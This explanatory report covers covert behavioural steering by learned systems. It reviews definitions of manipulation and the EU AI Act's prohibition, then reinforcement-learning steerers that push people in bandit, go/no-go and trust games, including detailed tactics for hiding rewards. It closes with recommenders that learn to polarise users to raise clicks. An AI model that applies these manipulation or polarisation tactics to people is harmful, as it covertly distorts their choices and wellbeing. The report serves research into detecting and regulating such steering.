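# Detecting covert steering of people by learned systems, and the test beds used to study it

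## What is covert behavioural steering, and how does it differ from persuasion?

Covert steering means changing a person's behaviour towards a system's goal while the goal, the means or the influence itself stays hidden from that person. This report covers steering by learned systems, such as video recommenders, chat assistants and companion apps, whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers study this steering in test beds, which are controlled environments where the experimenter knows whom the system steered, how, and towards what. Steering is harder to find outside the laboratory, and George, Iyer and colleagues claim in *Attractor Inversion* that no practical method for detecting steering through rewards existed before theirs.

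A laboratory game shows steering in a simple form. In each round, a player clicks one of two squares on a screen and sees a smiling face (a reward) or a sad one (no reward). Before each click, an algorithm decides which of the squares will give a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it cannot simply reward one square and never the other, but it controls the timing. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this algorithm on 157 people recruited online, who on average picked the square it was steering them towards in 70% of rounds. Each face accurately showed what the algorithm had assigned to the chosen square before the click.

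The game is a version of the two-armed bandit task, named after slot machines, in which a player must learn from experience which of two options with unknown payoffs to prefer. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* describes the task as widely used in human neuroscience. The algorithm learned its timing through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The rule that links what it has observed so far to what it does next is called its policy.

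The game has two kinds of reward. The player's rewards are the smiling faces. The algorithm, or steerer, receives r = 1 in each round where the player picks the target action (the choice the steerer is trained to make more frequent) and r = 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, which is the expected number of target choices in the session. Because the objective is the total, the steerer can give up a target choice now if that leads to several later.

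### Steering as a difference

The figure of 70% means little until there is something to compare it with. A usable definition of steering is a difference between two probabilities:

steering = P(target action, under the system) − P(target action, under the reference condition)

The reference condition is the situation without steering. For the bandit game, Dezfouli and colleagues took 50% as their baseline, which gives a steering effect of 20 percentage points. They reasoned that a player has no obvious reason to prefer either square because both carry the same number of rewards, though they acknowledge that this argument is slightly naive. If people lean towards one side of a screen anyway, the real figure is somewhat different.

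The reference is much harder to pin down for a recommender. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a survey of the concept, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what the absence of a recommender would mean: random recommendations, a newest-first feed, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. The choice can change even the sign of the measured steering. Suppose, as an invented example, that the target action is watching another video after midnight, and that 40% of an app's users do so on a given night. If the share would be 30% with a newest-first feed, 45% with a competitor's recommender and 10% without any such app, then steering comes to +10, −5 or +30 percentage points, respectively.

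Carroll and colleagues reject using people's earlier selves as the baseline, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good. A news recommender that keeps somebody informed, for example, has changed that person's beliefs. Some researchers instead try to estimate "natural shifts", the changes a person would have gone through without the system. This is better, but it requires a value judgement, because a natural shift may itself be towards more extreme politics, and it is not clear why that should count as neutral.

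Probably no reference condition suits every purpose. A workable rule is that the reference should differ from the system only in the feature being tested. To find out whether the timing of rewards steers people in the bandit game, researchers need a reference with the same 25 rewards on each square but with the timing shuffled. Someone deciding whether to install the video app at all needs a comparison with having no app.

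Nobody can experience both conditions at once, so experimenters randomly assign people to either the system or the reference condition. The two groups then differ only by the treatment and by chance, and the chance differences become small with enough people. The difference between the groups in the share of target choices estimates the average steering effect. This average would be zero if a system pushed half of its users 20 points towards an action and the other half 20 points away from it. The comparison also does not show whether anyone noticed the steering.

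### What can be hidden

Three different things can be hidden from a person, and they do not always go together.

The goal is the behaviour the system steers people towards. In the bandit game, nothing on the screen shows which square the algorithm is steering players towards, whereas everyone knows that an online shop is there to sell.

The means is how the system brings about the behaviour. The shop's customer may know the goal without knowing that a discount appears when a model predicts she is about to leave the page.

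The influence itself is the change the system causes in the person's behaviour. A player could know that an algorithm favours the left-hand square and that it works by timing rewards, yet still put her own clicks down to a hunch. Conversely, people sometimes feel a pull to keep scrolling but cannot say what produces it or what purpose it serves.

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. People may not know how the system makes decisions, how it was trained, or that it is operating at all, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer about which of these matters could fit every context. A single question such as "did you notice anything?" is therefore not enough to measure covertness. Steering can also be covert without anyone keeping a secret, because a system may arrive at a strategy that even its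 designers do not understand.

### Persuasion, nudging, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion works through reasons that the other person can inspect. The persuaded person generally knows that somebody is trying to change their mind and can accept or reject the attempt. Covert steering removes that choice by hiding the influence. For Carroll and colleagues, a person who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while one who is aware but does not assent has been coerced. The line between persuasion and manipulation is less clear than this suggests, since a graphic picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet gives a smoker no new information, yet few people would call it manipulation.

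Carroll and colleagues adopt the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, in which a person is left with only one acceptable option. The victim's reasoning is intact and leads them to the option the coercer wants. In the bandit game, both squares stay available throughout, but the player's judgement changes. A search engine that hides some results from a person with nowhere else to look comes closer to coercion, even though the person may not notice.

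A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them or changing what they cost. The standard example is the default on an organ donor form. Many people leave it unchanged out of inertia, so the choice of default has a large effect on registrations. Nudging only partly overlaps with covert steering. If the form openly explains its default, nothing is hidden, but a default that varies between users according to a prediction of who will fail to change it hides how it influences them.

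Most definitions of deception require the deceiver to intend to create a belief that they think is false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation can also use the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real recent crashes. The bandit steerer also manipulates without making false statements. A player may come away wrongly believing that one square held more rewards, but no message told her so. This is one reason why checking a system's statements for falsehoods will miss some kinds of steering.

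### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, even between two humans. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which the definitions differ, but do not settle on a definition themselves.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. To look for one, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training rewards. If a path leads from the decisions through the user's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to change those preferences. Such a path exists for a recommender trained to maximise total future clicks. The time horizon matters because no recommender can make somebody addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually. A system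 with an incentive may still not act on it, because too little data or training may keep it from finding the strategy. Even without an incentive, a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by accident.

The *intent* criterion separates accidental effects from patterns of behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds or moral status. One of several tests for intent, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had an alternative, and no other action had a better expected result under the system's model of the world. This is hard to apply to a language model because its model of the world cannot readily be determined. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system would adapt its policy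 if its actions had different effects. This is closer to a practical test, since researchers can change how people respond and see whether the system changes its behaviour to keep its influence.

Whether a system without intentions can manipulate people is disputed. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation refers to "intentionally and covertly influencing" decisions, which suggests that it cannot. A definition that leaves out intent could also cover too much. A system in training tries things at random, and it seems odd to call a single trial manipulation because it happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. However, the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that even a human manipulator need not intend to manipulate, and that it is enough to have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it. A definition that requires intent would also be very hard to enforce, because there is no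 agreed measure of intent.

Lawyers have proposed ways to avoid having to show that a system itself has intentions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests taking the intention from the designers, the product or the user, or replacing it with foreseeable harm, as negligence law does. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, keep intent but define it minimally, as a systematic pattern rather than chance. This definition seems sufficient for detection, because repeated observation can show whether influence is systematic. The bandit steerer easily meets it, since training selected its policy for the effect on players, and players with different habits would have produced a different policy. The definition doesn't settle who is to blame, but Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible regardless.

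*Covertness* is the third axis. Franklin and colleagues call it a good proxy for manipulation, though one that can backfire in some cases. The fourth, *harm*, raises the problem of the reference condition again, because a common definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Some authors leave harm out and count all intentional influence as manipulative, which is too broad because it includes a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises by reinforcement learning. Such a program is meant to change what pupils believe, and they may have asked for it. The bandit steerer involves incentive, thin intent and covertness but hardly any harm, since a preference for one of two squares leaves a player barely worse off.

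### The test in the EU AI Act

European law does make harm a condition for prohibiting certain manipulative AI practices, under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission approved draft guidelines on interpreting the article. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates to July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word.

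The prohibition applies only to someone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Several other elements must also all be present, with a plausible causal link between them.

The first is the technique, which must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the prohibition even to systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data, or by gaming human feedback, without anyone intending it, so "purposefully" does not require human intent. Incidental manipulation is not prohibited if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The technique need not be covert, because the Act also covers people who notice the attempt but cannot resist it. An experimenter using a test bed knows the technique, having built or trained it, whereas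 an investigator studying a product in use has to infer it.

The technique must also have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" what people do, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This is the legal version of defining steering as a difference, and a randomised comparison measures it quite directly, though it doesn't match the legal test exactly. The Commission borrows from consumer law, where a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer. The average consumer is expressly not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a given percentage of people changed their behaviour. No numerical threshold separates a minor influence from a material one. And if a system tailors its influence so closely that the average person is a poor guide, authorities may look at specific individuals, about whom an experimental average is much less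 informative.

The distortion must also work by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's idea of an informed decision includes knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. By that standard, a person who doesn't know that a system is influencing them lacks relevant information. An experiment can measure this impairment only indirectly, by testing what people know about their options, asking whether they noticed the influence, or letting them choose again after an explanation. A court would have to decide whether such results amount to "appreciable" impairment.

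The last condition is significant harm, to the person or to others, that has occurred or is reasonably likely. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission weighs its severity, scale and duration, whether it can be undone, and how vulnerable the affected people are. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so contributes to suicidal behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, considers the threshold for the whole prohibition high and parts of it very subjective. Much influence remains lawful, such as a music service that reads users' moods and picks songs to match while avoiding too much depressing material.

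Experiments are also least useful for studying harm. No ethics committee would let a researcher cause significant harm to measure it, and harms like dependence may take months to build up, far longer than an ordinary laboratory session. An experiment can show that a system shifts behaviour in a harmful direction when the stakes are small, but showing that it is likely to cause harm in daily life requires evidence about real users over longer periods.

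## How can a system steer choices through rewards alone?

The bandit steerer learned its timing by trial and error, without being given a theory of how people learn. This takes far more practice than human players can supply, so Dezfouli and colleagues first built a simulated player from the records of people who had played the game without a steerer. They trained steerers against it for up to 900,000 iterations each and compared 18 combinations of training settings before picking one. They then tested the steerer on new people.

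### Building a simulated player

The stand-in, or learner model, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises the sequence so far. After each round of the bandit game, it takes in the player's choice and the outcome, updates this state, and estimates how likely the player is to click each square next.

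Older models of choice start from an equation for how people learn and estimate a few of its parameters. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, argued that such equations may be too rigid to fit real behaviour, and instead trained a recurrent network to predict each next choice. They demonstrated the method on 101 people playing a two-armed bandit, 67 of whom had unipolar or bipolar depression. Fixed-point analysis, a way to look for steering in choice records, starts from this kind of network.

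Fitting the network means adjusting its weights, Θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

Here aₙₜ is the choice that person n made in round t, and πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability the network gave to that choice beforehand. With natural logarithms, a round adds 0.22 to the total if the network gave a probability of 0.8 to the square the person clicked, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

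The choices for the bandit game came from 484 people, in data that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had released with *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which announced a public contest in steering. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network with only ten cells (the units that hold the internal state) to these choices. They kept it small because a steerer will push the simulated player into situations that hardly anyone in the original data met, such as a very long run of rewards on one square, and the network's predictions there may be poor. This problem, called extrapolation error, is a particular danger here because training the steerer favours any tactic that raises its score, including one that works only because of a flaw in the simulation.

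### Closed-loop and open-loop steering

During training, the steerer interacts with the learner model over one session after another, while the learner model's weights stay fixed. Before each round, the steerer receives the learner model's internal state and next-choice probabilities, the round number, and the number of rewards already assigned to each square. It then selects one of four allocations: a reward on both squares, on neither, on the target only, or on the other square only. The steerer is itself a neural network, and it learns to estimate, for each allocation, how many times the learner model will choose the target before the session ends.

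The software enforces the budget. It gives a square no more rewards after the 25th, and if a square is still k rewards short with k rounds left, it assigns that square a reward in every remaining round. The steerer can postpone the unwanted square's rewards, but if it postpones all 25, every click on that square earns a reward in the last 25 rounds of a 100-round session, and a player who tries it once may well keep choosing it.

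When a real person takes over making the choices, the learner model keeps running alongside them. It updates its internal state from the person's clicks and outcomes, and the steerer uses that state to decide the next allocation. Dezfouli and colleagues call this arrangement closed-loop because the steerer's next action depends on what that person has done so far.

An open-loop steerer has no information about the person it is steering. It learns about human behaviour indirectly during training, where its score depends on how the learner model responds. In use, it can exploit only the habits that people have in common, so it treats two players with opposite habits the same way, apart from any randomness in its policy. Its practical advantage is that it needs no live access to anyone's choices.

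Simulating the user first is also useful outside reward games. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) describes a system that intervenes through visual feedback and has the same shortage of data. Its developers train one agent to imitate users, then use it to generate as much data as they need to train a second agent that intervenes.

### How to hide a reward

The steerer's main trick is easiest to follow with a simpler learner than a person. Q-learning is a model in which the learner keeps a value, Q, for each option, which is a running estimate of how well that option pays. After choosing an option and receiving R (1 for a reward, 0 for none), the learner updates the value of that option:

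Q(new) = (1 − α) × Q(old) + α × R

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. The value of the other option does not change, because the learner has found out nothing about it. The next choice follows a softmax rule, which turns the difference between the two values into a probability:

P(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(target) − Q(other))))

The sensitivity β determines how strongly the difference affects the choice, and at β = 0 the learner chooses either option with equal probability. These equations are standard in research on learning. For instance, *Distinct roles of striatal direct and indirect pathways in value-based decision making* applies them to mice choosing between a left and a right target.

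For example, a learner might start with both values at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 3, so it picks each option with a probability of 50%. If it picks the target and finds a reward, the target's value rises to 0.5, and the probability of choosing it again is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%.

The steerer still has 25 rewards to place on the other option. If it places one now, the learner has only an 18% chance of finding it and will most likely click the target again. If the target goes unrewarded in that round, its value halves to 0.25 and the probability of choosing it next falls to 68%. If the steerer rewards the target as well, the value rises to 0.75 and the probability to 90%. If the learner instead clicks the other option and finds the reward, both values are 0.5 and the learner is equally likely to choose either option next.

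These figures also show how much placing one unwanted reward reduces target choices. If neither option carries a reward, the chance of a target choice in the following round averages 70.4% across the possible clicks. Placing the unwanted reward on the other option lowers that average to 64.6%, a loss of about 6 points. If the steerer had placed the same reward in the first round, when the learner was as likely to find it as not, the average would have dropped from 50% to 34%, a loss of about 16 points. A single early reward on the target therefore greatly reduces the loss from placing the unwanted one.

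Dezfouli and colleagues tried their method on Q-learners before they tried it on people. They generated choices from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, fitted the recurrent network to those choices without building in the Q-learning equations, and trained a steerer against the network. The steerer got 73.8% target choices from the network and 73.4% from the Q-learners, so the network was a good substitute. Dan and Loewenstein had already trained a neural network to steer a Q-learner round by round. It got 70% target choices, but they knew the Q-learner's equations.

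The tactics resemble those in the worked example, with one refinement. In the first half of a simulated session, the steerer gave only a few rewards to the target. These kept the probability of a target choice at around 70 to 80%, because the other option had no rewards in that period. Towards the end, the steerer placed the other option's unwanted rewards in rounds when the learner was likely to choose the target, and it made target rewards more frequent to offset any of these that the learner happened to find.

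### Steering people in the bandit game

The steerer reached 70% with people, lower than its 76.4% against the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the test players may have differed from the people in the original data. Extrapolation error would also lower the result, and they didn't separate the two explanations.

The researchers examined simulated sessions against the learner model of people to see how the steerer works. In one session, the steerer first rewards every choice of the target square. Once the model has settled on that square, the steerer places rewards on the other one, where the model doesn't collect them. It also rewards the target only some of the time, which saves rewards for later and hardly lowers the probability that the model chooses the target. After the model makes a stray click on the other square, the steerer rewards the target more often for a while,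 and the model returns to it.

A second session shows a tactic that depends on one simulated player's habit. After an unrewarded click on the unwanted square, this player usually goes back to the target. The steerer places a reward on the unwanted square in the next round, when the player has probably left. A player who clicked the unwanted square once more would have collected the reward.

These are simulations, so they show which tactics work on the model. It is fair to infer from the 70% result that the tactics work on people for the same reasons, but the experiment did not vary the tactics one at a time.

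The steerer that works well on people is quite different from the one that works well on Q-learners. Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the two steerers and measured how often each got the learner to make the target choice. All four results below come from simulations, so the column for people shows results for the learner model, not human players.

| | Against the model of Q-learners | Against the model of people |
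|---|---|---|
| Steerer trained on Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Steerer trained on people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Most of the effect disappears when the steerer trains with a learner that doesn't match the player it later meets. The budget, the game and the training method were the same in each case, so the steerer's power must come largely from how close this match is. Anyone who wants to steer people this way needs good data on how those people, or people like them, respond.

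### Provoking errors and building trust

The other two experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues show how widely the method applies. One of them does not reward the player's choices. It is a go/no-go task in which shapes appear one after another, and the player presses the space bar for the common shape (such as an orange circle) and does nothing for the rare one (such as a blue triangle). The rare shape appears in 35 of the 350 rounds, and the steerer decides only when those 35 occur. It aims to cause as many mistakes as possible, counting both presses for the rare shape and missed presses for the common one.

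Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, and trained an open-loop steerer against it. The steerer knew only the round number and how many shapes of each kind it had already used. They tested it on 139 new people, who made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the 9.5 in the random order. The effect is small in absolute terms, though they point out that the task gives a steerer very little scope to influence people.

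The steerer learned to spread the no-go shapes over the whole session, with more of them towards the end. This schedule took advantage of a pattern in the random-order data, where people made more mistakes on these shapes as the task went on. Saving all the shapes for the end would probably have put players on the alert for a short stretch and reduced their errors.

This task has a better reference condition than the 50% baseline in the bandit game, because both groups saw the same number of each shape and only the order differed. But the researchers recruited the steered group after the random-order group instead of assigning people to groups at random. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more errors. If the steerer pushed some careless players over that limit, the measured effect was smaller than the real one.

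The third task is a trust game between an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units of money and sends an amount x to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns an amount r. The investor ends the round with 20 − x + r and the trustee with 3x − r. Their combined total is 20 + 2x, so it grows with the amount the investor sends, but the trustee doesn't have to return any of the money.

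People played the investor and the steerer played the trustee, who could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment, which gives a trustee a reason to be generous early. The researchers then trained two steerers against a learner model fitted to these data. The profit-seeking steerer was rewarded each round with its own earnings, the tripled investment minus the repayment (3x − r). The fairness-seeking steerer received no reward until the last round, when it received a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings.

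In tests on 209 people, the profit-seeking steerer made high repayments at first and then cut them sharply. If an investor sent only about a fifth of the endowment in an early round, the steerer returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment in the next round. It repaid nothing in the last round, when there was no later investment to encourage. It earned significantly more than a random trustee or the fairness-seeking steerer.

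The fairness-seeking steerer, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' totals than the random trustee or the profit-seeking steerer did. Its task was harder than splitting each round evenly. The players earn the same amount in a round only if the repayment, r, equals 2x − 10, where x is the amount the investor sends. An investor who sends 10 units should get 10 back, a third of the tripled sum, which leaves both players with 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the formula gives a negative repayment, so the trustee falls behind even when it keeps everything. To reach a fair result, the steerer first has to get cautious investors to send more, so it too repays generously in the early rounds. The investors did not choose this goal, though they might have approved of it.

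Earnings are a poor measure of steering in this game, because a trustee that keeps more of each investment will earn more even if investors behave exactly as before. The profit-seeking steerer's higher earnings therefore mix what it gained by influencing investors with what it gained by paying them less. Since steering is defined as a difference in behaviour, the relevant comparison is how much people invest with each trustee. Investments rose over the rounds under the fairness-seeking steerer.

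### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein ran a contest to test whether a quantitative model of choice is better for steering people than the rules of thumb that psychologists and advertisers use. They called steering with models "choice engineering" and steering with qualitative principles "choice architecture". Each team had to design a reward schedule for the bandit game, with 100 rounds and 25 rewards on each side, that would make players favour the target as strongly as possible.

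Teams could enter either a static schedule, fixed before the game began, or a dynamic one, a program that set each round's rewards based on the player's earlier choices and outcomes. These correspond to open-loop and closed-loop steering, though neither had to involve machine learning. Even the static track offers about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules, too many to test on people, but a designer with a model of the player can search among them by computer. A designer without a model might rely on the primacy effect, the outsized influence of early experience, and put all the target side's rewards at the start and all the other side's at the end.

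In simulations on a Q-learner, Dan and Loewenstein found that the primacy schedule, a rule of thumb, produced 55% target choices, and the best static schedule that their search found for a Q-learner produced 64%. A schedule designed for the wrong model of the learner can do worse than the rule of thumb. On the same Q-learner, a static schedule suited to a different model of choice, called CATIE, produced 53% target choices, and a dynamic schedule built for CATIE produced 52%.

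The contest tested which model describes people. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winning schedule relied on CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition. CATIE stands for contingent average (what happened after similar runs of outcomes in the past), trend, inertia (a tendency to repeat the last choice) and exploration. A schedule built around CATIE has little effect on a Q-learner's choices but steers people better than the Q-learning schedules do, so Q-learning leaves out something important about how people play this game. The result agrees with the cross-tests of Dezfouli and colleagues.

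The organisers' results paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. That conclusion is too broad for the whole contest, because CATIE's win was in the static track, and even there its margin over intuition is uncertain. *Behind RaCaS*, a competitor's account, describes a static schedule his team built from psychological hunches. It got roughly 64% target choices, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. The significant gap that Technion UK reports may be between CATIE and the intuitive schedules in general, rather than the best of them.

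The team's intuitive strategy closely resembles the one the steerer learned. The team put most of the target's rewards early in the session. They expected people not to switch immediately after a reward, so they hid the other side's rewards in rounds where players were unlikely to switch, and left the rest for the end.

For the dynamic track, the same team wrote an algorithm called RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"). The idea came from informal trials in which colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic of the rewards. The team guessed that people enjoy following a pattern and will stick with an option that has one, even when its rewards are no better than the alternative's.

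Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, set out rules for rewarding clicks on a target side. In rounds 1 to 11, every second click on the target earns a reward. The interval then lengthens to every third click up to round 25, every fourth up to round 40 and every fifth up to round 60. It then shortens to every fourth click up to round 80 and every third until the end. If the player tries the other side, the sequence stops until the player commits to the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, an easier version of the pattern starts.

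The system rewards the other option only in rounds when it also rewards the target, or in the final rounds. When both options carry a reward, a player who has learned the pattern expects a reward on the target and has little reason to choose the other option. In the Q-learner example, the probability of another target choice rises to 90% in this case.

Players facing RaCaS made the target choice 69.8% of the time on average, the best result in either track. The organisers recruited 3,521 people across the static and dynamic entries and randomly assigned each to one schedule, sending more players to schedules that were doing well. RaCaS received 262 of them. The team entered two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result does not depend on a single sample. Each version beat the best static schedule by about five percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals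 of 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 points, respectively.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with 50%. Every schedule had the same budget, so differences in results between them come from the timing of rewards and chance. Any general preference for one side of the screen would have affected players under every schedule.

Players under RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could have expected from clicking at random. Someone who clicked the target in all 100 rounds would also have won exactly 25. But a player who keeps exploring can do better, because the non-target side often gives a reward on nearly every click towards the end. Those who chose the target in 40 to 60% of rounds averaged 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else under RaCaS. At one cent per reward, the difference is worth 3.4 cents. Players who explore more may differ in other ways,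 so steering may not explain the whole gap.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also found a feedback loop that sustained the preference. The more a player stuck to the target, the more rewards RaCaS could place unseen on the other side. When the player tried that side, it was often empty, which made it look worse than it was and discouraged another try. Players drew reasonable conclusions from the outcomes they saw, but the algorithm had made those outcomes unrepresentative.

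This loop makes it harder to show that people value regularity for its own sake. RaCaS offers a pattern while hiding the other side's rewards, so even a learner with no interest in patterns would come to prefer the side where it found more rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether players liked the predictability, the feeling of control or something else. They propose comparing algorithms that differ in how regular their rewards are, and asking players how much control they felt. If an irregular schedule hid the other side's rewards equally well but produced a weaker preference, that would be good evidence that the pattern itself attracts players.

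### Does steering need a learned system?

Steering choices in this game does not require machine learning. Rules based on two researchers' idea about human nature produced 69.8% target choices, and the steerer that Dezfouli and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning produced 70%. The two were never compared on the same group of players, so we cannot tell from these figures which is better. But both had the same budget and players from the same online labour market, and the results are close enough to rule out the idea that only machine learning can achieve an effect of this size. Steering also does not require a program that reacts to the player, since a fixed list of rewards reached about 64%.

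Learning replaces the designer's insight. The RaCaS team had to notice that people look for patterns, turn this into rules, and refine the rules through trials on themselves and their colleagues. The result works for one game. Dezfouli and colleagues used broadly the same procedure for three tasks, and in the trust game they replaced a selfish goal with a fair one by changing the formula for the steerer's training reward. Training found the tactic of rewarding an alternating player's abandoned square, so they did not have to invent it.

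For each task, the researchers needed records from between 232 and 770 people doing that task, and the cross-tests suggest that records from the wrong kind of player would have been of little use. Collecting such records in a laboratory is expensive, but a company whose product logs every choice and outcome would already have them. However, choices in a real product are far more varied than clicks on two squares, so a model of them may be much less accurate.

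None of these results shows whether the players noticed anything. In every case, a researcher had chosen the algorithm's goal before the first round, whether that was a particular square, certain mistakes or a division of the money.

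## Do systems learn to steer people when asked only to please or engage them?

Unlike the researchers in the reward games, companies usually train their systems on broad goals that don't include changing people, such as more clicks or better ratings. This training can still lead to steering if users who have changed click more or give better ratings than users who haven't.

The idea that a system asked only to please or engage people may learn to steer them involves three claims that need different evidence. A diagram or a calculation can show that an incentive to steer people exists. Researchers have to train a system and examine what it does to find out whether it learns to act on that incentive, and they need data on people to show that the system changed them.

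### How changing a user can pay

Suppose, as an invented example, that a news app shows a reader one article on Monday and one on Tuesday, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. She clicks only if the article suits her mood, which the app cannot observe. On Monday, there is a 55% chance that she wants to read about cooking and a 45% chance that she wants politics. A cooking article leaves these odds as they were. A political article draws her into a running story, so on Tuesday she wants politics with a probability of 80%. If the app picks the best article on Tuesday, the expected clicks are:

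cooking on Monday: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

politics on Monday: 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25

The political article is the worse recommendation on Monday, but it earns more reward over the two days because it makes the reader easier to predict. The reward would be the same whether she was glad of her new interest or later regretted it.

The app's choice depends on how much weight training gives to Tuesday's click. Reinforcement learning sets this weight with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The app shows her the politics article if 0.45 + 0.80γ is greater than 0.55 + 0.55γ, which is true when γ is above 0.4. A system with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it counts only the immediate click, so it shows her the cooking article.

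*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its user base easier to predict. The user base can change because individual users develop new interests or because hard-to-predict users leave. These two changes can look the same in total click figures.

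### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave the incentive a formal definition, in work that they first circulated in 2021. They begin with a causal influence diagram containing the recommender's decisions, its record of the user's past clicks, and its reward. They then show that the diagram lacks something. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the interests that the record does not capture, and adding it opens a new path:

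recommendation → later interests → later clicks → reward

The recommender can influence these interests without observing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if changing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect interests. The two worlds differ only in that effect, which a programmer can remove in a simulator but nobody can remove in real people.

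The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five types of user differ in how likely they are to click on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Recommendations can change users through one rule. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulator multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a factor that averages more than 1, until the probability reaches 75%. Right-wing users who see left-wing articles become more likely to click on right-wing ones in the same way.

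The recommender learns by Q-learning, but its update replaces R with R + γ × (the highest Q in the next situation). The added term gives recommendations credit for the later clicks they make possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ to 0.999, so a click 29 recommendations later counts 97% as much as an immediate one.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles, which gave it information about the user's tastes. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, articles that matched their tastes. It used the same strategies with four types of user that training had not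 included.

If the factor were exactly 1.2 (an invented figure), four right-wing articles would raise a strong-left user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75% ceiling. The system would get about 0.4 clicks from those four articles and 19.5 from the remaining 26 left-wing ones, or about 19.9 in total. It would get only 12 by showing left-wing articles throughout without polarising the user.

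A much cruder recommender, which picked at random for the first third of the session and then recommended only the source with the best click rate, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because Q-learning kept settling on the polarising strategy even though another strategy earned about as much. But the comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the crude recommender's random picks come from the opposing side, so it also polarises users by accident.

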